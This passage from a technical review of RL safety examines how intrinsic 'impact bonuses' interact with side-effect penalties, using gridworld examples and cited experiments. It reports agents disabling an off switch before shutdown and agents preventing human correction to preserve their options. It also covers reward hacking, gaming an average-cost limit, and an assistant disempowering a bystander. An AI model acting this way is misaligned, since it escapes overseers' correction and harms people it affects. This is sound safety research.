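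In this case, both terms favour letting the vase break. The same calculation gives a better result in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant example, where both terms favour letting the customer eat, but neither term depends on whether the outcome is good.

This assumes that the embedding includes the vase or the sushi. If it also included the lamp, RIDE would reward the robot when the lamp changed colour, but the stepwise penalty would not apply to those changes.

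### Distance travelled and distance from the start

A penalty with the start-state baseline depends on how far the current state is from the state at the start of the episode, while RIDE's bonus adds up the changes along the way. An agent that makes a change and undoes it can therefore collect the bonus twice and then avoid the penalty, because it is back in the state where it started.

With λ = 0.05, the robot receives a penalty of 0.025 for each step the door is open. Opening the door and closing it on the next step therefore brings a penalty of 0.025 and a bonus of 0.05 + 0.05/√2, or about 0.085. The count lowers the bonus each time, but the bonus still exceeds the penalty in each of the first 15 rounds. Without the count, it would do so in every round.

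The start-state baseline does treat the vase differently from the door. Once the robot has broken the vase, it receives a penalty of 0.025 at every remaining step and can't stop it. With 60 steps left, the penalties total 1.5, compared with a bonus of 0.05. But if the robot breaks the vase on the last step, it receives the penalty only once and gains 0.025 overall. An agent that could tell how much time was left would do best to leave the vase alone until the last step. The inaction baseline gives the same results here because it coincides with the start state in a static world.

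If a penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the start, any damage after the first irreversible change earns a bonus without increasing the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw this limitation in 2020 when they tested a reward for being able to return to the start, without any impact bonus. In their puzzles, an agent collects coins and can push boxes out of its way. A collected coin disappears, so the agent lost this reward by doing its task. It then pushed boxes against walls, where it could not retrieve them, as often as an agent without the extra reward. Both did so twice per episode in the puzzle with two boxes and three times in the one with three.

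### Rewards and charges for gains in ability

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for the gains in ability that causal action influence and empowerment reward. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve if it acted optimally. A robot that can easily walk over to a box could already achieve most of the value of any goal involving the box, so walking there adds little penalty.

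Suppose an auxiliary goal is to reach the box. If the robot takes a step towards it instead of standing still, it arrives one step sooner, which raises the attainable value by a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor for the auxiliary goals. The increase is 0.4% when γ is 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, and 25% when γ is 0.8. This fits their experiments, in which low discount factors led to a substantial penalty for movement. A designer who combines the bonus and the penalty therefore has a reason to use a high discount factor for the auxiliary goals, so that the penalty doesn't discourage the robot from approaching objects.

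The conflict is much sharper when the agent would lose the ability by doing nothing. An agent that disables its off switch just before a shutdown keeps all of the empowerment it would have lost by doing nothing. A penalty only for losses doesn't discourage this, and Krakovna and colleagues, like Turner, found that agents with such a penalty disabled the switch. Their agents had no impact bonus, and adding an empowerment bonus would strengthen the reason to disable the switch, so the choice of penalty would matter even more.

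The bonus and the penalty also differ in timing. A robot arm receives a bonus for causal action influence at every step while it holds an object. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, when the arm grasps the object, because an arm that then does nothing keeps holding on. If the penalty is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.05 per step, the total bonus equals the penalty after ten steps of holding, so a penalty large enough to outweigh the bonus for one step can still be too small to outweigh the total.

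### Rare damage

If each breakage of the vase adds one to both of C-BET's counts, for the view and for the change, the nth breakage earns a bonus of 1/(2n), which is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the tenth. With a weight of 1 on C-BET's bonus and a relative reachability penalty of 0.5λ, a robot with λ = 0.1 gains from the first nine breakages and breaks even on the tenth.

After that, the penalty is larger than the bonus, so breaking another vase would lower the robot's total reward. But each time C-BET's counts are randomly reset, the bonus exceeds the penalty again for the next nine breakages. To deter the robot from the start, the designer needs a λ above 1, ten times the value that was enough for RIDE in the corridor. This is partly because C-BET's bonus has a larger weight.

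The bonus and the penalty don't conflict over every rare change. If an agent rarely picks up a key but can put it back where it was, relative reachability with γ_r = 1 imposes no penalty, and the agent keeps C-BET's full bonus.

The table summarises the comparisons, assuming that the bonus and the penalty use the same embedding wherever both measure state distance:

| Bonus | Penalty | Where they conflict | Where they agree or don't conflict |
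|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | State distance, stepwise inaction baseline | Every change the agent makes in a static world | Both favour letting outside events run their course |
| RIDE | State distance, start-state baseline | Changes that last | Both favour undoing a change |
| RIDE | Relative reachability | Changes the agent can't undo | Reversible changes cost little or nothing |
| RIDE | Attainable utility preservation | Changes that greatly alter what the agent can achieve | Changes with little effect on its goals cost little |
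| C-BET | Relative reachability | Rare damage | Rare changes that the agent can undo |
| Causal action influence or empowerment | Attainable utility preservation | Gains in ability, above all by avoiding shutdown | Both usually discourage losses of ability |
| Empowerment | Relative reachability | Giving up some options to gain more | Both discourage the loss of options |

### How far empowerment agrees with a penalty

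Empowerment is the intrinsic reward that acts most like a penalty. According to Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that maximised it would have a reason to avoid irreversible side effects, but also a reason to interfere.

In the corridor, while the vase is whole, the robot can bring about any of four outcomes within two steps, because the door can be open or closed and the vase whole or broken. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Once the vase is broken, only two outcomes remain, assuming the pieces give the robot no new options, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. With β = 0.1, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 at every later step, whereas RIDE would have rewarded the breakage with 0.05.

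The sushi restaurant example shows how preserving options can cause harm. While the dish is on the belt, the agent can leave it there or move it, but it loses both options once the customer has eaten the dish. An agent that maximises its empowerment has the same reason to take the dish away as it has to spare the vase, because empowerment doesn't depend on who removes an option.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested a closely related reward. They reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent receives an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. A state n steps away contributes γⁿ to the reward, and an unreachable state contributes nothing.

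A two-state example shows how easily such a reward leads to interference. Suppose a dish will be eaten unless the agent prevents it. The agent can keep both outcomes available by holding the dish back, since it can let someone eat it later. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains by holding the dish back unless a future task that needs the dish eaten is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs it uneaten.

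Their remedy is to reward the agent only for options that would also exist if it had done nothing since the start of the episode. If the agent needs n steps to reach a state and an agent that had done nothing would need n′ steps, the contribution is the smaller of γⁿ and γ^{n′}. This can also be written as

min(γⁿ, γ^{n′}) = γ^{n′} − max(γ^{n′} − γⁿ, 0).

The agent's actions don't affect the first term on the right, and the second is the loss that relative reachability penalises. In a deterministic environment, a capped reward for keeping options open therefore gives the agent the same incentives as a penalty for losing them. Without the cap, the agent also gains by preserving options that would otherwise have disappeared, which is why it takes the sushi.

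The experiments bear this out. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, for agents that computed the reward exactly:

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Cornering the box | Trapping boxes in the two-box coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no cap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
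| Future tasks, capped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A version that estimated the reward with a neural network was less reliable. It took the sushi in 64% of episodes without the cap and in 5% with it. Either way, it broke the vase in 12% of episodes and trapped about one box every two episodes in the two-box puzzle. The cap prevented most of the interference but did not reduce the errors that led to side effects. The environments are tiny, and the researchers chose the weight of the extra reward separately for each agent.

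Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give another reason for the agreement. They consider an agent that doesn't yet know the true goal, and a person who reveals it with probability p at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

(1 − p) · expected reward now + p · expected value of the best policy once it knows the goal.

The second term rewards the agent for staying able to pursue many goals. The paper compares this to a taxi driver without a customer, who waits near many likely pick-up points. If the person is unlikely to correct the agent soon, p is small and the agent has little reason to preserve its options.

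The model assumes that the agent can't influence whether the person reveals the goal. But in a shared environment, an agent that maximises its own ability may prevent people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it. A bonus for ability and a penalty for side effects therefore stop agreeing when the agent's options compete with people's control over it.

### Whose options count

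Some researchers avoid part of this problem by rewarding an assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps, but the assistant can then interfere with someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk to goals that keep reappearing in new places, and the assistant can move the boxes that block their way. During training, they reward the assistant for the user's empowerment, which they compute from the user's actual behavior instead of from the action probabilities that would maximize it.

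They then compare the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the test condition, the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

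A penalty based on reachability might miss this kind of harm. Suppose the bystander can still get to every square, but only when the assistant happens to move a box. Every state remains reachable, but the bystander's own actions have less effect on what happens. Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability would stay the same here, while the bystander's empowerment would fall. The experiments test a reward for another person's empowerment rather than the agent's own, so they are indirect evidence about impact bonuses. They do show that an agent can interfere with people even without a bonus for its own power.

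### Bonuses used only in training

A bonus used only in training can still affect how the finished agent behaves. The finished agent receives no reward, but it runs with a fixed policy that was learned from the training reward. Side-effect penalties also often act only through training, and those penalties would be useless if terms in the training reward had no effect on the finished policy.

The reply does not distinguish damage done during learning from habits that remain afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction between safe exploration, which means avoiding harmful actions during training, and the side-effects problem, which is to remove the incentive for such actions. They class the first as a problem of learning and the second as a problem of reward design. A method that solves one may not solve the other.

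**Damage during learning.** A simulator restores a broken vase at the start of the next episode, but a real robot does lasting damage. If it broke one vase in each of the 2,000 episodes that the simulated arm needed to learn to hold an object, it would break 2,000 vases. Using the bonus only in training doesn't prevent this, since the damage happens during training. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that exploring out of curiosity is unacceptable in many real settings, and give the example of a self-driving car that must not run over pedestrians.

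Adding a side-effect penalty doesn't solve the problem of side effects during learning. In their 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues started the penalised agents with entirely random actions and reduced the randomness over 9,000 episodes. They chose the penalty's weight based on how the agents behaved in the last 100 episodes. An agent can therefore score well on side effects even if it caused many while learning.

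Removing the bonus when training ends does not change the policy, which has already learned to maximise the task reward and the bonus together. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe an early case from Ng and colleagues in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. To prevent this kind of behaviour from remaining, the designer would have to remove the bonus earlier and keep training on the task reward. Forbes and colleagues note that reducing the bonus's weight until the unwanted behaviour disappears may make the bonus less useful, and in general doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

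Further training on the task reward removes only the habits that reduce that reward. Suppose the robot has learned to step aside and break the vase on its way to the goal. If this takes one extra step and γ is 0.99, the discounted reward for reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.99, so further training only weakly discourages the habit. If the vase stands on the shortest route, breaking it takes no extra time, so further training does not discourage it.

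With C-BET, a bonus used in an earlier phase still affects behavior in the new task, because the agent carries its exploration scores over. If pushing the vase had the score of 2 that opening the door had in the earlier example, the robot would at first push the vase 71% of the time. To make all four actions equally likely, the task score for pushing has to fall to −2, and only the task reward can lower it. Parisi and colleagues warn that an environment may contain harmful objects that would have made the agent curious in the first phase.

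Theoretical guarantees don't cover this case. Forbes and colleagues tested Generalized Reward Matching and a related conversion on DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, and both methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy. But the proof that these conversions preserve the best policies requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for most empowerment-based bonuses. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential, whereas in current systems novelty fades and value estimates improve during training.

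*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines reward hacking as converging on behaviour that maximises the combined task reward and bonus at the expense of the task reward, and proves that bonuses of a certain form resist it. Even a bonus that met every condition of the proof would protect only the task reward. If that reward depends only on reaching the goal, a robot that breaks a vase on the shortest route loses none of it, so the breakage doesn't count as reward hacking by this definition. To train the habit away, the designer has to include the vase in the reward, either directly or through a side-effect penalty.

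## Evidence of harmful change and designs that limit it

An impact bonus can reward damage as readily as useful work, but researchers have done little to measure how often this happens. The experiments that come closest mostly involve harm to the agent itself or harm that the task reward already penalizes.

### The moving-obstacles test

Raileanu and Rocktäschel warn that RIDE may draw an agent towards actions that greatly change its environment, even when those actions are undesirable. They tested this in a MiniGrid task in which the agent starts in a random place and has to reach a fixed goal among moving obstacles. Hitting an obstacle gives the agent a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Although they say that chasing obstacles brings large bonuses, the RIDE agent learned to avoid obstacles at several levels of difficulty.

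This is weak evidence about side effects because the task reward penalizes the harm. RIDE's average bonus for opening a door in a seven-room maze was 0.049, so if hitting an obstacle earned a similar bonus, the penalty was about 20 times as large. An agent that collided also lost its chance of reaching the goal and every later bonus. The corridor robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase and can continue afterward.

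A small change would make the test more informative. If collisions carried no penalty and didn't end the episode, researchers could count them and compare RIDE with a bonus that doesn't reward impact.

Parisi and colleagues didn't test their warning that C-BET may make an agent curious about harmful objects. During the first phase of training, reaching a state in which the agent can die still ends the episode. The agent then loses all later bonuses, so it has a reason to avoid dangers to itself. It has no such reason to avoid breaking a vase, because it can keep exploring afterward.

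### Harm to the agent and to bystanders

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted how often agents died while exploring a grid with lava and slippery ice. Lava ended the episode, and the agent could not control where it would end up on ice. One agent received a reward for information gain, another for one-step empowerment, and a third for the sum of the two. Each had 10,000 steps and no task reward.

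The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slipped from the ice into the lava. The empowerment agent never died because it stayed where it started. The agent with both rewards explored most of the grid and found more new states per death. When Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that learned its own representation from images, combining the rewards gave a smaller advantage.

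Empowerment looks safe in this test partly because the grid had nothing to pick up or break. In experiments by Seitzer and colleagues, a robot arm rewarded only for influence over an object picked the object up.

Bonuses for rare experiences can also attract agents to danger. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recall that agents trained with random network distillation placed themselves next to hazards, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls", because such moments were rare and therefore rewarded.

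The clearest measurements of harm to others come from Yang and colleagues, whose assistant often lowered a bystander's empowerment while raising its user's. They also prove a condition under which this must happen, based on trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with a reference assistant. Suppose each such action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and the assistant takes ten more of them than the reference assistant would. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and ends up worse off if the assistant's other actions restore less than that.

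A robot with a bonus for its own influence might harm bystanders in the same way, for example by keeping the only key, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They also kept the bystander's behaviour fixed, whereas a real person might learn to work around the assistant.

### The missing experiment

Searches of research preprints found no experiment that trains an agent with an impact bonus in SafeLife or in the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small test environments. Someone may have run one without posting a preprint.

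SafeLife would be a better choice than the gridworlds for testing side effects. Turner and colleagues point out that each gridworld level has one side effect, which happens immediately, while SafeLife offers many opportunities for damage that unfolds over time. No cells appear or die in the eight squares around the SafeLife agent, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. Wainwright and Eckersley also score SafeLife agents separately on task reward and side effects.

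The experiment should start with levels whose patterns stay still until the agent disturbs them, because moving patterns would make almost every screen new and RIDE's visit count would stop working. The designers would also have to make the task reward sparse, for example by giving it only when the agent finishes a level.

Researchers could compare five rewards: the task reward alone, and the task reward plus one of four bonuses (a count bonus, RIDE, C-BET, or causal action influence over the cells that matter to the task). They could test each reward with no penalty, with a state-distance penalty and with attainable utility preservation. Ten runs per combination would give 150 runs in total. The count bonus is an important control because any agent that explores more is likely to disturb its environment more, whether or not its bonus rewards the disturbance.

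For each run, the researchers would record the task reward and the number of green cells destroyed, during learning and afterwards in new levels. They would also record the bonus the agent received when green cells died. They would then remove the bonus, continue training on the task reward, and measure the damage again. They should compare agents that do the task equally well, since an agent that never moves destroys very little.

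| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| RIDE agents destroy more green cells than count agents | Rewarding impact adds to the damage that exploration causes |
| RIDE and count agents destroy equally many, and more than agents without a bonus | Exploration in general causes the damage |
| RIDE agents destroy no more than agents without a bonus | The bonus does no harm here, perhaps because the embedding leaves out green cells |
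| Damage is high during learning but low after more training on the task reward | The damage comes from exploring, not from lasting habits |
| Attainable utility preservation reduces damage, and RIDE still speeds up learning | The bonus and the penalty can work together |
| Attainable utility preservation removes both the damage and the faster learning | RIDE helped through the same kinds of change that the penalty discourages |

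A state-distance penalty computed in RIDE's own embedding should largely cancel RIDE's bonus, so agents trained with both should behave much like agents with a smaller bonus or none.

### Paying for influence over chosen objects

Designers can already make an impact bonus safer, for example by rewarding only influence over objects they have named, as Seitzer and colleagues do. A robot then gets no bonus for breaking a vase that isn't on the list. The designer has to know which objects matter to the task and needs a state description that lists each of them separately.

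A bonus tied to listed objects can still lead a robot to damage unlisted ones. Suppose that the robot earns a weighted bonus of 0.05 for every step it spends next to a box, and that a vase stands in the direct path. If going around the vase takes four more steps, going through it earns an extra 0.2 in bonus. The robot therefore has a reason to break the vase, even though breaking it earns nothing directly. The robot can also handle the box roughly and still earn the bonus, as long as it keeps its influence over the box.

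### Measuring the bonus and the penalty differently

A bonus and a penalty on the same distance can cancel, so a designer can compute them from different features. In the corridor, the bonus could depend only on the door and the penalty only on the vase. But the designer would then have to list everything fragile, and general penalties are meant to make such a list unnecessary.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation don't need the list. Instead, the designer needs a way to estimate which states the agent can still reach (for relative reachability) or a set of auxiliary goals (for attainable utility preservation). Both methods also need a suitable baseline and weight λ.

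These measures can still miss harm that leaves no lasting trace in the state. Suppose a robot switches a bedroom light on and off all night while someone is trying to sleep. The robot can always return the light to its earlier state, so relative reachability with γ_r = 1 imposes no penalty unless the state also describes how well the person slept. RIDE would reward every switch, though less each time.

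### Fading out a separate exploration policy

If exploration and the task conflict, Parisi and colleagues suggest fading out C-BET's exploration scores f_i while the agent learns its task scores f_e:

π = softmax(f_e + w · f_i),

where w shrinks over time. In the earlier example, an exploration score of 2 made the robot push the vase 71% of the time at first. If the task scores are all still 0, this falls to 48% when w is 0.5 and to 25% when w is 0.

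The designer has to know roughly how long the agent will need to explore. If w falls too quickly, the agent may never find the task reward, and if it falls too slowly, the agent keeps pushing things for longer. Fading also doesn't prevent damage that happens before w is small. If the robot first reached the goal by going through the vase, the task scores may come to favour that route and continue to do so after the exploration scores have gone.

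Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mention two methods. Action Guidance, from Huang and Ontañón (2020), learns separate policies for the task reward and the added reward. Policy-invariant explicit shaping, from Behboudian and colleagues (2022), reduces the added reward's influence so that the best policy for the task is unchanged by the end of training. Both are designed to protect task performance, so they don't help with damage that the task reward doesn't penalize.

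### Scaling the bonus automatically

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) replaces a fixed schedule with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). EIPO looks for the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus among those that earn as much task reward as possible.

Nobody knows this maximum in advance, so the program estimates it by training a second policy on the task reward alone. The first policy, which also receives the bonus, learns from

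r = (1 + α) · task reward + bonus,

where α sets how much extra weight the task reward gets. If the first policy earns less task reward than the second, α rises. If it earns more, exploration is helping and α falls. With a step size of 0.5, for example, a shortfall of 0.4 in task reward raises α by 0.2.

The program trains the two policies in turn and switches whenever progress stops. To reduce the experience it needs, it improves one policy using steps collected by the other. This works only if the two behave similarly, so the program limits how far apart each update can move them.

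Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. In every episode, dots appeared at random places in the corridor, so they always looked new. The dots kept distracting an agent with an RND bonus. An EIPO agent did better than this one and slightly better than one without a bonus. Its α fell for about the first half million steps and rose once the agent had learned to find the goal.

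They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games. EIPO with RND had a 65% chance of beating an agent without a bonus, compared with 49% for ordinary RND. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which suggests that no single schedule suits every game. On the games where RND helps most, EIPO scored about as well as the best version of RND. The gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with curiosity in place of RND, and they reported no test with an impact bonus.

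EIPO requires little advance knowledge from the designer, since the same starting α and step size worked across all the Atari games. But the task reward has to include everything the designer cares about. Even if EIPO worked perfectly, an impact bonus would make it choose the policy with the most rewarded impact among those that are best for the task. If two routes to the goal are equally short and only one goes through the vase, both earn the maximum task reward, so EIPO would choose the one that breaks the vase.

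### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer can also set a limit on side effects and let the agent maximise its task reward and bonus within that limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward and the total cost must stay below a limit d.

In the corridor, a limit can succeed where a state-distance penalty fails. Suppose again that opening the door and breaking the vase each change the embedding by 0.5 and earn a bonus of 0.05, leaving out discounting and the robot's own position:

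| Choice | Task reward and bonus | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door and take the detour | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Open the door and break the vase | 1.10 | 1.0 |

No penalty weight λ made the detour the best choice. A limit of 0.5 on the total change in each episode did, because opening the door and then breaking the vase would exceed the limit.

However, the standard formulation limits only the average change across episodes. The robot could toss a coin at the start of each episode, break the vase on heads and do nothing on tails. Its average change would be 0.5, which is within the limit, and its average reward would be 0.55, more than it gets from the detour. The limit protects the vase only if it applies to every episode.

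The designer also has to know how much change the task needs. A limit of 0.4 would stop the robot from opening the door, and a limit of 1 would let it break the vase. Relative reachability makes the limit easier to choose. With γ_r = 1, only breaking the vase counts toward it, so any limit below 0.5 per episode works.

Unlike a penalty, which reduces the agent's reward for each additional piece of damage, a limit on damage gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. An agent with an impact bonus may therefore cause as much damage as the limit allows.

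*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that separating the objective from safety prevents an agent from trading harm for reward. It also addresses the damage that a penalty allows during learning by requiring the agent to stay within the safety limit in every episode. Its formal setting assumes that small changes in state or action cause only small changes in cost, with a known bound on how fast the cost can rise. A vase at the edge of a table fits this assumption poorly, since a tiny push can be enough to break it.

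Agents can also exceed a limit because they underestimate future costs. If the limit is 25 and the agent predicts 24 for behaviour that costs 30, it will treat the behaviour as safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects for this by adding an intrinsic cost, based on the agent's memory, that steers it away from hazards. In simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25, this made cost estimates more accurate and helped agents stay within the limit. It worked better than adding a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15.

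An agent may need examples of harmful behaviour to recognise it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses an intrinsic reward to produce varied behaviour, including attempts that reach the goal and others that violate the safety constraint. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot collecting examples this way would have to cause some of the damage it was meant to learn to avoid.

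### Learning which changes are desirable

Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest developing algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact. This would keep the agent safe and stop it from wasting time on large changes that don't help with the task. In the corridor, such an algorithm might learn to multiply the bonus by 1 for opening the door and by 0 for breaking the vase. They add that different kinds of impact might correspond to separate skills, which a higher-level policy could choose between.

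Two methods from 2026 capture part of this distinction. One adapts the weight given to curiosity, and the other compares predicted futures with and without an action. But both favour whatever is useful for the task, so they could come to favour breaking the vase if that shortens the route to the goal.

Demonstrations can provide information that the task reward lacks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses cases in which the designer can't write down the constraints. It describes a general approach in which the program learns cost functions that are low for what the expert did and high for other behaviour, then trains a policy that keeps these costs within limits. If people always open the door but walk around the vase, the program can learn to assign a high cost to breaking the vase. A designer could then use the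 learned costs to limit an impact bonus.

The designer needs demonstrations in which experts could have done harm and avoided it. If no expert came near a vase, the program has little basis for treating it as fragile. The program can also make the opposite mistake and forbid a harmless action because the experts never needed it. An impact bonus makes both mistakes more likely to matter, since it encourages the agent to try changes that the experts never made.
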